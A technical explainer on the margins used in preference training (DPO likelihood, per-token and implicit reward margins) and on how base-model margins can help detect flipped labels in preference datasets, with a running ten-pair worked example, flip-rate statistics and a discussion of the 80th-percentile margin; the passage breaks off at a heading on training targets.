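The subtraction is the same for every kind of margin, and only the score changes.

| Margin | Score for each response | Before preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Total likelihood | Log-probability of the response | Usually not zero |
| Per-token likelihood | Log-probability divided by length in tokens | Usually not zero |
| Implicit reward | Change in log-probability since the start of training, times β | Zero for every pair |
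| Reward model | Output of a separate model trained on preferences | Requires a second model |

As Li points out, a total likelihood margin of $\log 2$, about 0.69, means that the model gives the chosen response twice the probability of the rejected one. Reward-model scores can't be read as probability ratios in this way. Researchers also use "margin" for the gap between the ratings annotators gave two responses, which doesn't involve a base model. For example, in one of their baselines, Tsai and colleagues kept only pairs in which the chosen response had the top average rating of 5 and the rejected response was at least two points lower.

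The implicit reward margin from DPO cannot serve for a diagnosis before training. Let $M_\pi$ be the total likelihood margin under the model in training and $M_0$ the total likelihood margin under its frozen starting point. Rearranging the terms of the DPO loss gives

$$\text{implicit reward margin} = \beta\,(M_\pi - M_0).$$

The two models start out identical, so this margin is initially zero for every pair, whatever $M_0$ is. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) describes $M_0$ as a constant offset for each example, set entirely by the reference model. A base model's margin must therefore be a likelihood margin, unless a second model supplies the comparison.

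Because of the offset, the two kinds of margin can also keep opposite signs during training. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $M_0 = -24$, the model starts to rank the chosen response higher only when the implicit reward margin reaches 2.4. By then the loss on that pair has fallen from 0.69 to 0.087. Chen and colleagues prove the general form of this result. They also trained Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF, a dataset of crowdworkers' choices between assistant responses. When validation loss was lowest, the model had reversed its ranking on fewer than 10% of the pairs it initially ranked against the label.

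One way to get a nonzero difference is to subtract the log-probabilities of two different models. In *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on three sets of human-written answers and scored each response by how much its log-probability rose. On held-out data, all three scores ranked human answers above the original model's answers in essentially every case. But the scores agreed only weakly with preference labels in three datasets, and among responses of similar length, the agreement fell to chance or reversed. A margin between two models measures what the second model learned, which in this case was how people write rather than what they prefer.

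The term "implicit reward" can also mislead. In SimPO, a variant of DPO with no reference model, it means the per-token log-probability times $\beta$. SimPO's implicit reward margin is therefore a per-token likelihood margin scaled by $\beta$, and it is usually not zero at the start of training.

### When two margins disagree about a pair

Selecting training data by reward-model margin or by implicit reward margin can lead to opposite decisions about the same pair. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, observed that some methods keep pairs with large reward-model margins, while others keep pairs with small implicit reward margins. If both margins are large, the first rule keeps the pair and the second discards it, and if both are small, the reverse happens.

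Huang and colleagues combine the two in a metric they call alignment potential:

$$M_{AP} = |r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)| - |\hat r(x,y_c) - \hat r(x,y_r)|$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score and $\hat r$ is the language model's implicit reward. The value is high when the reward model's scores for the two responses differ widely but the implicit rewards do not yet, which suggests that the language model can still learn from the pair.

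Huang and colleagues use the absolute value of each margin because the two margins sometimes have opposite signs. In one example, the reward model that supplied the labels scored a wrong answer higher by 6.2, while the language model's margin was −5.5. Without absolute values, the gap would be 6.2 − (−5.5) = 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average, and the mislabelled pair would rank among the most valuable. With absolute values, the gap is 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. They also took the top 10% of pairs under each version and asked GPT-4 to judge them again. GPT-4 agreed with the original labels notably more often on the pairs selected with absolute values.

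This works for selecting training data, but diagnosing label noise requires the sign, which the absolute value removes. A pair with margins of 6.2 and 5.5 would also score 0.7, although nothing about it suggests a wrong label. An analyst looking for label flips should keep both signed margins and read the pairs where the signs differ. The example also shows that the language model can be right when it disagrees with the label, though one case doesn't show how often this happens.

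### The length problem, and ten pairs to work with

Probabilities never exceed 1, so each extra token lowers a response's log-probability or at best leaves it unchanged. Total likelihood margins therefore favour short responses. Take a chosen response of 40 tokens with a total log-probability of −60 and a rejected response of 20 tokens with −36. The total margin is

$$-60 - (-36) = -24,$$

which makes the rejected response about 26 billion times as probable. But the chosen response averages −60/40 = −1.5 per token and the rejected one −36/20 = −1.8, so the per-token margin is

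$$-1.5 - (-1.8) = +0.3.$$

The model found the chosen response easier to predict, token for token, and the total was lower only because there was more to predict.

This example is pair 7 in the running set of ten. The lengths and log-probabilities below are invented. The last column contains the margins given earlier, which are per-token likelihood margins.

| Pair | Chosen: tokens | Chosen: log-prob. | Rejected: tokens | Rejected: log-prob. | Total margin | Per-token margin |
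|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | −90 | 25 | −45 | −45 | −1.2 |
| 2 | 60 | −120 | 40 | −60 | −60 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 20 | −34 | 50 | −75 | +41 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 80 | −128 | 80 | −120 | −8 | −0.1 |
| 5 | 10 | −15 | 10 | −15 | 0 | 0.0 |
| 6 | 50 | −70 | 30 | −45 | −25 | 0.1 |
| 7 | 40 | −60 | 20 | −36 | −24 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 50 | −60 | 50 | −90 | +30 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 30 | −33 | 40 | −80 | +47 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 20 | −16 | 25 | −80 | +64 | 2.4 |

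Pairs 3, 6 and 7 change sign between the last two columns. Someone who reviewed the pairs with negative total margins would read pairs 6 and 7 but miss pair 3, whose total margin is positive only because the chosen response is short. Its per-token margin is slightly negative. Which pair looks most suspicious also depends on the score, since pair 2 has the lowest total margin and pair 1 has the lowest per-token margin.

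Dividing by length does not entirely remove its effect, because padding can raise the average. If the rejected response in pair 7 gained 20 tokens of stock phrases at −0.5 each, its average would rise from −1.8 to −1.15, and the per-token margin would drop from +0.3 to −0.35. Short responses also have noisier averages. One rare word that lowers the log-probability by an extra 10 shifts the average of a 20-token response by 0.5, but that of a 400-token response by only 0.025. Chen and colleagues also caution that nobody knows how to sample text from length-normalised probabilities, so a ranking based on them may not describe what the model would write. That matters less for a diagnosis, which only needs a score that is informative about the label.

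### How often base models agree with the labels

The share of pairs with a positive margin shows how informative the score is on a given dataset. Chen and colleagues call this share ranking accuracy. Li calls it pairwise reference alignment and defines it as the probability that a model's score ranks a randomly drawn pair the same way the label does. Chen and colleagues count an exact tie as agreement and Li does not, so by per-token margin the ten pairs above score 60% under Chen and colleagues' definition and 50% under Li's.

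Chen and colleagues measured agreement on random samples of 1,000 pairs. The results for the pretrained Llama 2 7B are typical of the ten models they tested that had no preference training.

| Dataset | Source of the preferences | Total | Per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (test) | Crowdworkers | 46% | 52% |
| Stanford Human Preferences (test) | Reddit votes | 24% | 45% |
| Alpaca Farm (validation, ties removed) | Several annotators per pair | 42% | 53% |
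| Synthetic Instruct GPT-J Pairwise | Synthetic | 78% | 94% |

The total margin agreed with fewer than half the labels on the first three datasets. On the Reddit data it contradicted three labels in four, as one would expect if voters favoured longer answers. Dividing by length raised agreement on HH-RLHF and Alpaca Farm to about chance, given a sampling error of three points either way. Model size made little difference on HH-RLHF, where the per-token margin agreed with 50% of labels for GPT-2 and 53% for Mistral 7B. Preference-trained models did no better there.

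Later measurements are more encouraging. On RewardBench, Li found that per-token agreement for Qwen2.5 base models rose with size, from 61% at 0.5 billion parameters through 67% and 69% to 73% at 7 billion. The instruct versions ranged from 63% to 77%. Agreement was high on code and lower on adversarial, refusal and safety pairs. These figures do not show that the problem Chen and colleagues found is absent in newer models, because the datasets differ, and agreement for Llama 2 alone ranges from 45% to 94% depending on the dataset. But Li tested all the models on the same pairs, so the gain with size is real within that family, and today's much larger base models may agree more often.

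Agreement limits how useful a negative margin can be. Suppose that 10% of labels are flipped, that flips are equally likely on every pair, and that the model ranks a share $a$ of correctly labelled pairs as the label does. Reversing a label reverses the sign of its margin, so a share $a$ of the flipped pairs will have negative margins, along with a share $1-a$ of the correct ones. The share of flips among all negative margins is then

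$$\frac{0.1\,a}{0.1\,a + 0.9\,(1-a)}.$$

At $a = 0.52$, 11% of the pairs with negative margins are flips, hardly more than in a random sample. The share rises to 23% at $a = 0.73$ and 64% at $a = 0.94$. With the total margin on HH-RLHF, where $a$ is about 0.46, it is 9%, so reviewing the pairs with negative margins would find slightly fewer flips than reviewing a random sample.

Kong and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels in a dataset called Golden HH and scored the pairs with a Llama 2 7B model that had no preference training. The differences in perplexity centred on zero for flipped and clean pairs alike, so they could not be used to tell the two apart. Separation appeared only after the model was trained on about 50 clean pairs. An analyst should therefore check how often a base model's margins agree with the labels on some trusted pairs from the same dataset before relying on them.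 Li calculates that 738 independent pairs are enough to estimate this agreement rate to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, and 185 are enough for ten points. With ten pairs, the same formula gives an error of 43 points.

### What a likelihood margin measures besides quality

A base model is trained to predict text, so its score reflects anything that makes text predictable. Li lists word frequency, typical style, length, formatting and how the tokenizer splits words, and concludes that a more likely response is not necessarily more useful, safer or more correct.

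Repetition can lower a response's perplexity because a sentence is easy to predict once it has appeared. On two question-answering tasks, *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) found that highly redundant responses had lower perplexity than good direct answers by GPT-4o, even though the scoring model was unlikely to write in that redundant style. It also found that putting an example response in the prompt shifts the scores towards responses in the example's style, so worked examples in the prompt can bias every margin in a dataset.

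A margin can also depend on which model wrote each response. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) used a fine-tuned 7B model to score rejected responses from several Qwen2.5 models to the same 24,248 prompts. Text from the 7B instruct model averaged −0.18 per token and text from the 0.5B model −0.37. That difference of 0.19 is about as large as the average margin of 0.20 that Li found for the 7B base model on RewardBench. Text from larger models did not always score higher, since the 1.5B model's text scored above the 3B model's. If one response in a pair comes from a model closely related to the scoring model, part of the margin may reflect that relationship.

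The scale of the margins also depends on the base model. On UltraFeedback, a dataset with preferences annotated by GPT-4, *ABC Align* (2024) reports average perplexities of 6.23 for chosen and 7.49 for rejected responses under the pretrained Llama-3-8B, and 6.83 and 11.76 under Mistral-7B. In log terms, these are per-token gaps of roughly 0.18 and 0.54 in favour of the chosen responses. The second gap is three times the first, so a margin of 0.3 might be large for one model and ordinary for the other, depending on how each model's margins are distributed.

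Human raters also seem to favour predictable text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and model a rater's reward as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_0(y \mid x) + \text{noise},$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight that raters give to familiar text. To estimate it, they took 6,874 pairs from the HelpSteer dataset in which both responses had the same correctness rating, and tested whether the likelier response, measured per token, was rated more helpful. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with an uncertainty of 0.07. Matching on correctness does not rule out other differences in quality, since conventional writing may also be clearer, so part of $\alpha$ could reflect a real merit of the text.

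If raters and base models both favor familiar phrasing, they will share some mistakes. A rater who picks a fluent, conventional answer over a correct but awkward one mislabels the pair, and the base model is likely to score the same answer higher. The pair then has a positive margin, so a review of pairs with negative margins will miss it.

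## Reading the distribution of margins

Four of the ten margins in the running example are negative, one is zero and five are positive. Their mean is 0.23, but without pair 10 it would be −0.01. In a dataset of thousands of pairs, the distribution is smoother, and its shape gives some evidence about how many labels are flips. The strength of that evidence depends on how well the base model ranks responses.

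### What each part of the distribution can mean

*RMO* (Ru, Huang and Zhang, 2026), a method for filtering preference data and training on it, treats small or negative margins as common signs of an ambiguous or noisy pair. But with a base model, a margin of any size can have several causes.

When the margin is large and positive, the label is probably right, but the comparison may have been easy. In pair 10, the rejected response averages −3.2 per token and the chosen one −0.8, so the rejected response might be garbled or in the wrong language. Bad labels can also have positive margins. *Aligner, Diagnose Thyself* (Li, Zhao and Zhang, 2026) objects to finding noise by perplexity difference alone, because a single measure misses cases such as fluent text with invented facts.

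A margin near zero may occur because the two responses are about equally good, as two greetings might be. It may also occur because the model can't detect a difference between them. For example, a small model might give 391 and 381 almost the same probability as the product of 17 and 23, although only 391 is correct. Or two effects may cancel, as when accurate content raises the score of the chosen response and an unusual format lowers it by the same amount.

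A negative margin may come from a flipped label, or from a correct label on a response to which the model assigns low probability. The chosen response in pair 1 averages −3.0 per token. It could be a careless answer that the rater clicked on by mistake, or a correct answer full of rare drug names. Raters who have uncommon tastes or read the prompt in a less common way also produce negative margins. Refusals do too, if a pretrained model gives a higher score to a fluent answer to the harmful request.

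### How random flips change the distribution

Suppose we knew which response in each pair was truly better and always subtracted the worse response's score from the better one's. Let $f$ be the density of these margins over the dataset. An analyst cannot observe $f$, because the labels determine the order of subtraction. A correct label gives the margin $m$, and a flipped label gives $-m$. If a share $\varepsilon$ of labels flip at random, the density of the recorded margins is

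$$g(m) = (1-\varepsilon)\,f(m) + \varepsilon\,f(-m).$$

One flip rate is enough here. Ordinary two-class data may need two, because errors may be more common in one class than in the other. But the order of the two responses in a preference pair is arbitrary, and swapping them also swaps the true label. *ROPO* (2024), a method for training on noisy preferences, uses this argument to treat label flips in either direction as equivalent.

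If the mean of $f$ is $\mu$, the mean of the recorded margins is $(1-\varepsilon)\mu - \varepsilon\mu = (1-2\varepsilon)\mu$. For a normal $f$ with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, flipping 20% of the labels lowers the mean from 1 to 0.6.

In a set of 1,000 pairs, 200 of them with flipped labels, the model ranks about 16% of pairs wrongly, so 127 of the 800 correctly labelled pairs have negative margins. It ranks about 84% of the flipped pairs correctly, which adds 168 negative margins because the labels on those pairs are reversed. The total is 295, up from 159 without flips.

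| | No flips | 20% flips |
|---|---|---|
| Mean margin | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Standard deviation | 1.00 | 1.28 |
| Share of margins below zero | 16% | 30% |
| Share of negative margins that are flips | 0% | 57% |

An analyst who reads all 295 pairs would therefore find that 43% of them are correctly labeled. The review would also miss 32 flipped labels whose margins are positive because the model ranks those responses wrongly too.

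Flips are more concentrated further down the negative tail. For a normal $f$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, the share of flips among pairs with recorded margin $m$ is

$$\frac{\varepsilon f(-m)}{g(m)} = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\,e^{2\mu m/s^2}}.$$

| Recorded margin | Share of flips |
|---|---|
| −2 | 93% |
| −1 | 65% |
| −0.69 | 50% |
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 0.5% |

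A pair is more likely than not to be a flip only when its margin is below −0.69. About 88% of pairs in the lowest tenth of margins are flips. At a margin of 0, the share of flips equals the overall flip rate, so a zero margin is no evidence for or against the label.

These shares depend on $f$ being normal, which gives it thin tails. A Laplace distribution with the same mean and standard deviation has heavier tails, and with it the share of flips rises to 81% at a margin of −1 and stays there for all lower margins. Base-model margins may well have heavy tails, because a single rare word can shift the average of a short response a long way. The pairs with the most negative margins are still the best place to start reading, but a margin of −4 may be no more suspicious than one of −2.

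A histogram will not necessarily show flips as a separate hump. In the normal example, the margins of correctly labelled pairs centre on 1 and those of flipped pairs on −1. With a standard deviation of 1, the two groups overlap so much that they form a single hump with a slightly heavier left side. Flips change the signs of margins but not their sizes, so $g(m) + g(-m) = f(m) + f(-m)$ for any flip rate, and only the signs provide evidence of flips.

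### When flips leave no trace

If $f$ is symmetric about zero, $f(-m) = f(m)$ and the recorded density becomes

$$g(m) = (1-\varepsilon)\,f(m) + \varepsilon\,f(m) = f(m).$$

If the model ranks the worse response higher as often as the better one, and by similar amounts, the histogram of margins does not depend on the flip rate. A dataset with no flips and one with 40% flips would have identical histograms, and every pair in a dataset would have the same probability of being a flip, whatever its margin. Using margins to find flips therefore requires a base model that already ranks responses better than chance, and many do not on some datasets.

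Kong and colleagues ran into this limit with their Llama 2 model, which separated flips from correct labels only after training on clean pairs. After that training, they fit two normal curves with the same spread and opposite means to the model's perplexity differences, one for correct labels and one for flips. This is the density $g$ with a normal $f$, and the fit estimates $\mu$, $s$ and $\varepsilon$ together. They then corrected the labels in the region where the weighted curve for flips is higher than the one for correct labels.

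In the example above, the curves cross at −0.69. Reversing every label below that point would correct 124 of the 200 flips but make 36 correct labels wrong, so the flip rate would fall from 20% to 11%. Reversing every label with a negative margin would lower it only to 16%, because all the labels would then follow the model's ranking, which is wrong for 16% of pairs.

The estimate of $\varepsilon$ depends on assuming that $f$ is normal. Without some assumption about the shape of $f$, any histogram is compatible with a dataset that has no flips, since we can set $\varepsilon = 0$ and let $f$ be whatever we observed. A heavy left side may come from flips or from large mistakes by the model. Trusted pairs can separate the two explanations because they show the shape of $f$ directly.

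A histogram can, however, put a ceiling on a uniform flip rate. Among margins of a given size, the negative share is

$$\frac{g(-m)}{g(m)+g(-m)} = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,\frac{f(-m)}{f(m)+f(-m)},$$

which is never less than $\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ is below one half. In the normal example, this share is 21% for margins of size 2 and 20% for margins of size 3. If only 3% of the margins of about size 3 were negative in some other dataset, its uniform flip rate could not be much above 3%, allowing for sampling error.

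The ceiling does not hold if flips depend on the pair, as they do in the noise models of Xu and colleagues and *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*. Flips concentrated on close comparisons are also harder to see. Suppose half of the labels flip for margins between −0.5 and 0.5 and about 10% flip elsewhere, so the overall rate is still 20%. The mean then falls to 0.78 instead of 0.6, and 25% of margins are negative instead of 30%. The same number of flips changes the histogram less because many of them only turn a small positive margin into a small negative one.

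All of this assumes that the scores stay fixed while the labels change, as a base model's do. Its mean margin then falls linearly with the flip rate and halves at 25%. Reward models trained on the flipped labels behave differently. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on HH-RLHF with between 0% and 50% of the labels flipped. The mean margin halved at a flip rate of 16% for a DeBERTa model and 33% for Gemma-2-2B. The DeBERTa model's margins shrank well before its ranking failed, since it still ranked more than 61% of pairs correctly when 30% of the labels were flipped.

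The swaps also raised the correlation between reward and response length, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped. Margins from a reward model trained on the suspect labels may therefore reflect response length, even if the base model's margins correct for it.

### The probability that one label is a flip

The histogram describes the whole dataset, but an analyst also wants to know how suspicious a particular pair is. Suppose we trust the reward difference $d$ between the two responses, measured as chosen minus rejected. Under uniform flips, the recorded label arises as a correct label with probability $(1-\varepsilon)\sigma(d)$ and as a flip with probability $\varepsilon\sigma(-d)$. By Bayes' rule,

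$$P(\text{flip} \mid \text{label}, d) = \frac{\varepsilon\,\sigma(-d)}{(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(d) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(-d)} = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\,e^{d}}.$$

The second form follows because $\sigma(d)/\sigma(-d) = e^d$.

| Reward difference $d$ | $\varepsilon = 0.05$ | $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | $\varepsilon = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| −3 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
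| −1 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.012 |

The probability is only 0.69 for a label that contradicts a reward difference of 3 because some raters sincerely prefer the worse response. Out of 1,000 raters comparing such a pair, about 47 would. If a tenth of the labels flip, about 95 labels favour the worse response by mistake and 43 do so sincerely, so 31% of the labels that look wrong match what the rater thought. At $d = 0$ the probability equals the flip rate, because neither label is more suspect than the other.

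The flip rate $\varepsilon$ matters as much as the difference $d$. At $d = -3$, the probability ranges from 0.51 to 0.83 across the flip rates in the table, and an analyst rarely knows $\varepsilon$ to within a factor of four.

An analyst must rescale a base-model margin before using it in place of $d$. The formula for normally distributed margins is the same except that $2\mu m/s^2$ replaces $d$. When $\mu = s = 1$, each unit of margin is equivalent to two units of reward difference, so a margin of −1.5 is as suspicious as a $d$ of −3.

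Ten pairs are far too few to estimate this factor, but they are enough to show the calculation. With a flip rate of 0.1, the observed mean of 0.23 implies $\mu = 0.23/0.8 = 0.2875$. Flips do not change the average squared margin, which is 0.877, so $s^2 = 0.877 - 0.2875^2 = 0.794$. Each unit of margin then counts as about 0.72 units of reward difference. Pair 1 has the lowest margin, −1.2, and a flip probability of 21%. This is roughly double the overall flip rate of 10%, but the label is still probably right. Pair 10, at 2.4, has a flip probability of 2%. The factor changes with the model and the dataset, so the size of a margin means little without a reference from the same data, such as the 80th-percentile margin.

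*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses this probability during training. It gives each label a confidence $w$, the probability that the label is correct, which is one minus the flip probability. Training alternates between two steps. The first computes $w$ for each pair from the current model and the current estimate of the annotator's reliability. The second trains the model on the recorded label with weight $w$ and on the opposite label with weight $1-w$, and moves each annotator's estimated reliability towards the average $w$ of that annotator's labels. If a dataset doesn't identify its annotators, all its labels share one reliability, which starts at 0.9.

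One of their examples is a prompt that asks for the topic of a text about a 2012 South Korean film and requires only a number from 1 to 14 as the answer. Both responses begin with 13, the correct number for films, but break the rule by adding an explanation. The rejected response stops there, while the chosen one goes on to invent further texts and classify them, sometimes wrongly. The method gave this label a confidence of about 0.037. With a reliability of 0.9, that would correspond to a reward difference of about −5.5.

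The low confidence seems right, because the chosen response breaks the same rule far more badly. But the score came from Mistral-7B-Instruct after training with the method on the same dataset, not from a base model. In the other published example, about identifying a noun phrase, the chosen response also runs on into unrelated material, and its confidence is 0.011. Two such blatant cases are not enough to show how well the method works on subtler ones.

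Cao and colleagues say that a confidence near zero turns training towards the opposite preference. Their practical algorithm, however, recomputes $w$ before each update, and the push on a pair is $w - p$, where $p$ is the model's current probability for the recorded label. As long as the estimated reliability is above one half, $w$ is greater than $p$ and the push still favours the recorded label. For the film example with a reliability of 0.9, the push is 0.03, compared with 0.996 under ordinary DPO, so the method nearly ignores the pair instead of reversing its label.

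They also prove that, with a perfectly calibrated model and unlimited data, repeating the reliability update leads to each annotator's true reliability. The proof requires that the model's probabilities are not all one half. If they were, $w$ would equal the estimated reliability for every pair, and the estimate would never change. DPO training starts in this state because the implicit reward margin is zero for every pair, so the method can separate correct labels from incorrect ones only after the model has learned something from the labels. The method makes no direct use of the base model's likelihood margins.

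The estimated reliability stayed close to the actual reliability in a test that treated GPT-4o's labels as the truth and flipped some of them. On MultiPref, most of the 227 annotators had estimates near 1, with a tail of lower values. An annotator in that tail may be careless, or may consistently prefer what the majority does not. Cao and colleagues warn that a badly misaligned starting model could assign high confidence to incorrect labels.

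The win rate also depended on the starting reliability. On a benchmark that corrects for length, Mistral won 28.5% of comparisons after ordinary DPO, 35.5% after training with a starting reliability of 0.9, and about 31% with starting values of 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55. The formula allows a label to be only correct or flipped, whereas PLC-DPO from Cho and colleagues adds a third category for ties.

### Pairs that stay negative after training

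Another way to find suspicious labels is to train a model on the whole dataset and see which labels its predictions still contradict. If most labels are correct and the model does not memorise individual pairs, what it learns from the other pairs can outweigh a flipped label.

An early example is *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, in which Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models from Llama 2 7B on the same HH-RLHF data in different random orders. They used the mean of the ten margins as the strength of each preference. About 25% of the pairs had a negative mean, even though all ten models had trained on their labels.

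In one pair, the user asks for help with a running routine. The chosen response asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the rejected one asks what kind of program the user wants. The pair's mean margin was 0.0027, near the middle of the scale. In another pair, the user asks for a singer's home address. The chosen response refuses and the rejected one supplies an address. That pair's mean margin was 9.16.

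To check the ranking, Wang and colleagues sorted a validation set by mean margin and had GPT-4 relabel it in groups of 500 pairs. GPT-4 agreed with 16% of the original labels in the lowest group, 54% in a group near zero and 96% in the highest. GPT-4 agreed with human annotators 91% of the time in the same project, so its errors cannot explain the 16%. However, the lowest group is only about 3% of the validation set, and agreement presumably rises further up the ranking.

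They also divided the training data into tenths by margin and trained a new reward model on each. Models trained on either of the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing on the validation set, and those trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. The highest tenth did not produce the best model, because training loss fell quickly to zero and the model learned surface patterns. A dataset made only of large positive margins may therefore be clean and still produce a worse model than a more varied one.

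Reversing the labels in the two lowest tenths improved the models trained on them, and Wang and colleagues concluded that most labels in the lowest tenth were incorrect. The GPT-4 check supports this for the lowest margins. The reversal experiment is weaker evidence because it shows only that those labels conflict with the rest of the dataset. HH-RLHF combines comparisons about helpfulness with comparisons about harmlessness, and a label that favours a cautious answer for harmlessness may conflict with many that favour fuller answers for helpfulness. Reversing the smaller group of labels would improve agreement with the larger group even if no rater had made a mistake.

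Ru and colleagues compute each pair's total likelihood margin twice, once with the base model and once with a proxy, a copy of the base model trained on the full dataset. They remove a pair if its margin is negative under the base model and even lower under the proxy. For example, they remove a pair whose margin goes from −10 to −15 but keep one that goes from −10 to −4, because training moved it towards its label. The fall from −10 to −15 also means that the pair's implicit reward margin is negative, so the filter removes a pair only when both its likelihood margin and its implicit reward margin contradict the label.

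This filter is stricter than flagging every negative base-model margin, and it should spare many correct labels on improbable text. It will miss flipped labels that the proxy has memorised. It can also flag a pair because of the responses' lengths rather than label noise. In pair 7 of the running example, the chosen response has 40 tokens and the rejected one 20, and the total margin is −24. If training lowered the log-probability of every token in both responses by 0.1, the chosen response's total would fall by 4 and the rejected one's by 2, so the total margin would fall to −26. The filter would remove the pair, even though its per-token margin would still be +0.3.

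A further step is meant to thin out the remaining pairs whose margins under the proxy are small in absolute value. The published formula for the probability of keeping a pair does the reverse:

$$P(\text{keep}) = \tfrac12\left[1 - \tanh\!\left(\frac{|m| - \tau}{\gamma}\right)\right]$$

With the reported settings $\tau = 14$ and $\gamma = 1$, a pair with a margin of 5 is almost certain to be kept and one with a margin of 25 is almost certain to be removed. The minus sign before the hyperbolic tangent is probably a misprint, since a plus sign would match the description, but it is worth checking before reimplementing the method from the paper.

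Ru and colleagues tested the two steps together on dialogues from HH-RLHF. With randomly composed training batches, filtering raised the length-controlled win rate of four small models by two to four percentage points over DPO. The benefit peaked when the filter removed about 10% of the data and declined beyond that. They did not check the labels of the removed pairs, so the gain could have come from removing flips or from removing correctly labelled pairs that were too difficult for models with one to three billion parameters to learn from.

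## The 80th-percentile margin as a reference

An analyst needs a reference value from the same model and dataset to judge the size of a margin. One candidate is the 80th-percentile margin, or Q80, the value below which 80% of the margins fall. The analyst can use Q80 as a unit for comparing models, as a target or ceiling for margins during training, or as a scale for deciding which margins are near zero. Each use needs its own justification, because a good unit for comparing models may be a poor training target.

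### Calculating Q80

To find Q80, sort the $n$ margins from lowest to highest and go to position $1 + 0.8(n-1)$. With ten pairs this is position 8.2, one fifth of the way from the eighth margin, 0.6, to the ninth, 0.9:

$$Q80 = 0.6 + 0.2 \times (0.9 - 0.6) = 0.66$$

This is linear interpolation. Other common conventions give values from 0.6 to 0.84 for the same pairs. In a dataset of thousands of pairs, neighbouring margins near the 80th percentile are usually so close that the choice of convention hardly matters.

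The margins above that position can grow without changing the result. If pair 10's margin rose from 2.4 to 24, Q80 would still be 0.66, while the mean would rise from 0.23 to 2.39. This matters for likelihood margins because they can have heavy tails, as Li also notes. Counting only the signs of the margins would also remove the effect of outliers, but it would discard all information about size.

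Changing a margin's sign does affect Q80. If pair 10 had the opposite label, its margin would be −2.4, the eighth and ninth margins would be 0.3 and 0.6, and Q80 would fall by nearly half, to 0.36. One flip can have this large an effect only because the set is so small.

Q80 also depends on the score. The total likelihood margins of the same ten pairs have a Q80 of 42.2.

### Why an upper percentile

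Random flips change the upper end of the distribution less than the middle. A flipped pair has a large positive margin only if the model strongly favoured the worse response. This is rare if the model ranks responses well, so flips mainly reduce the number of pairs in the upper tail. At a flip rate of 20%, the top 20% of recorded margins come almost entirely from correctly labelled pairs that would have been in the top 25% without flips, since 0.8 × 25% = 20%. Q80 therefore falls only to about the 75th percentile of the margins without flips.

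The table shows the effect for normally distributed margins with a mean and standard deviation of 1. The last column gives the standard error of each statistic in a sample of 1,000 pairs without flips.

| Statistic | No flips | 20% flips | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.032 |
| Median | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.040 |
| 70th percentile | 1.52 | 1.33 | 0.042 |
| 80th percentile | 1.84 | 1.68 | 0.045 |
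| 90th percentile | 2.28 | 2.15 | 0.054 |
| 99th percentile | 3.33 | 3.24 | 0.118 |

Flips lower the mean by 40% and the median by 29%, but Q80 by only 9%. Higher percentiles fall even less, but they are harder to estimate because few pairs lie near them, and heavy tails would make this worse.

This stability depends on using a scorer that was not trained on the flipped labels. *Aligning to Illusions* reports that reward models trained on such labels have smaller margins, and their Q80 would probably fall too.

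The ten pairs show a similar trade-off between percentiles.

| Percentile | Original margins | Pair 10 raised to 24 | Pair 10's label flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70th | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| 80th | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| 90th | 1.05 | 3.21 | 0.63 |

With only ten pairs, the 90th percentile lies between the two highest margins, so a single outlier can triple it. The outlier doesn't change the 70th percentile, but flipping the label cuts that percentile by more than half.

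These considerations favour a high but not extreme percentile. The choice of 80 is a convention, and 75 or 85 would work about as well. None of the training methods described below uses the 80th percentile.

### A unit for comparing models

Dividing every margin by Q80 removes differences in scale between models. Suppose a second base model gave the ten pairs margins three times as large. Pair 8's margin would rise from 0.6 to 1.8 and Q80 from 0.66 to 1.98, so the pair would measure 0.91 units under both models. Pair 1 would also measure −1.8 units under both, and pair 10 would measure 3.6. The two models in *ABC Align* differed in scale by about a factor of three.

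Dividing by the 80th-percentile margin removes only a factor common to all of a model's margins. If one model penalises long responses more than another, the two models will still order the pairs differently after rescaling. Changing the prompt format can also move some margins more than others.

Q80 fails as a unit when it is close to zero. Chen and colleagues found that the total margin from Llama 2 7B agreed with only 24% of the labels in the Stanford Human Preferences data. Only those 24% of margins were positive, so Q80 must have been near the bottom of the positive range, and dividing by such a small number could make ordinary margins look very large. If agreement fell below 20%, Q80 would be negative and the division would reverse every sign.

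Margins that are equal in units can also have different flip probabilities. In the normal example with 20% flips, a margin one unit below zero is −1.68, and 88% of pairs with that margin are flips. For the ten pairs, a margin one unit below zero has a flip probability of only 15%, using the earlier rough estimates and a flip rate of 10%. A negative margin is stronger evidence against the label in the normal example because the spread is lower relative to the mean and there are more flips.

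### Targets in training

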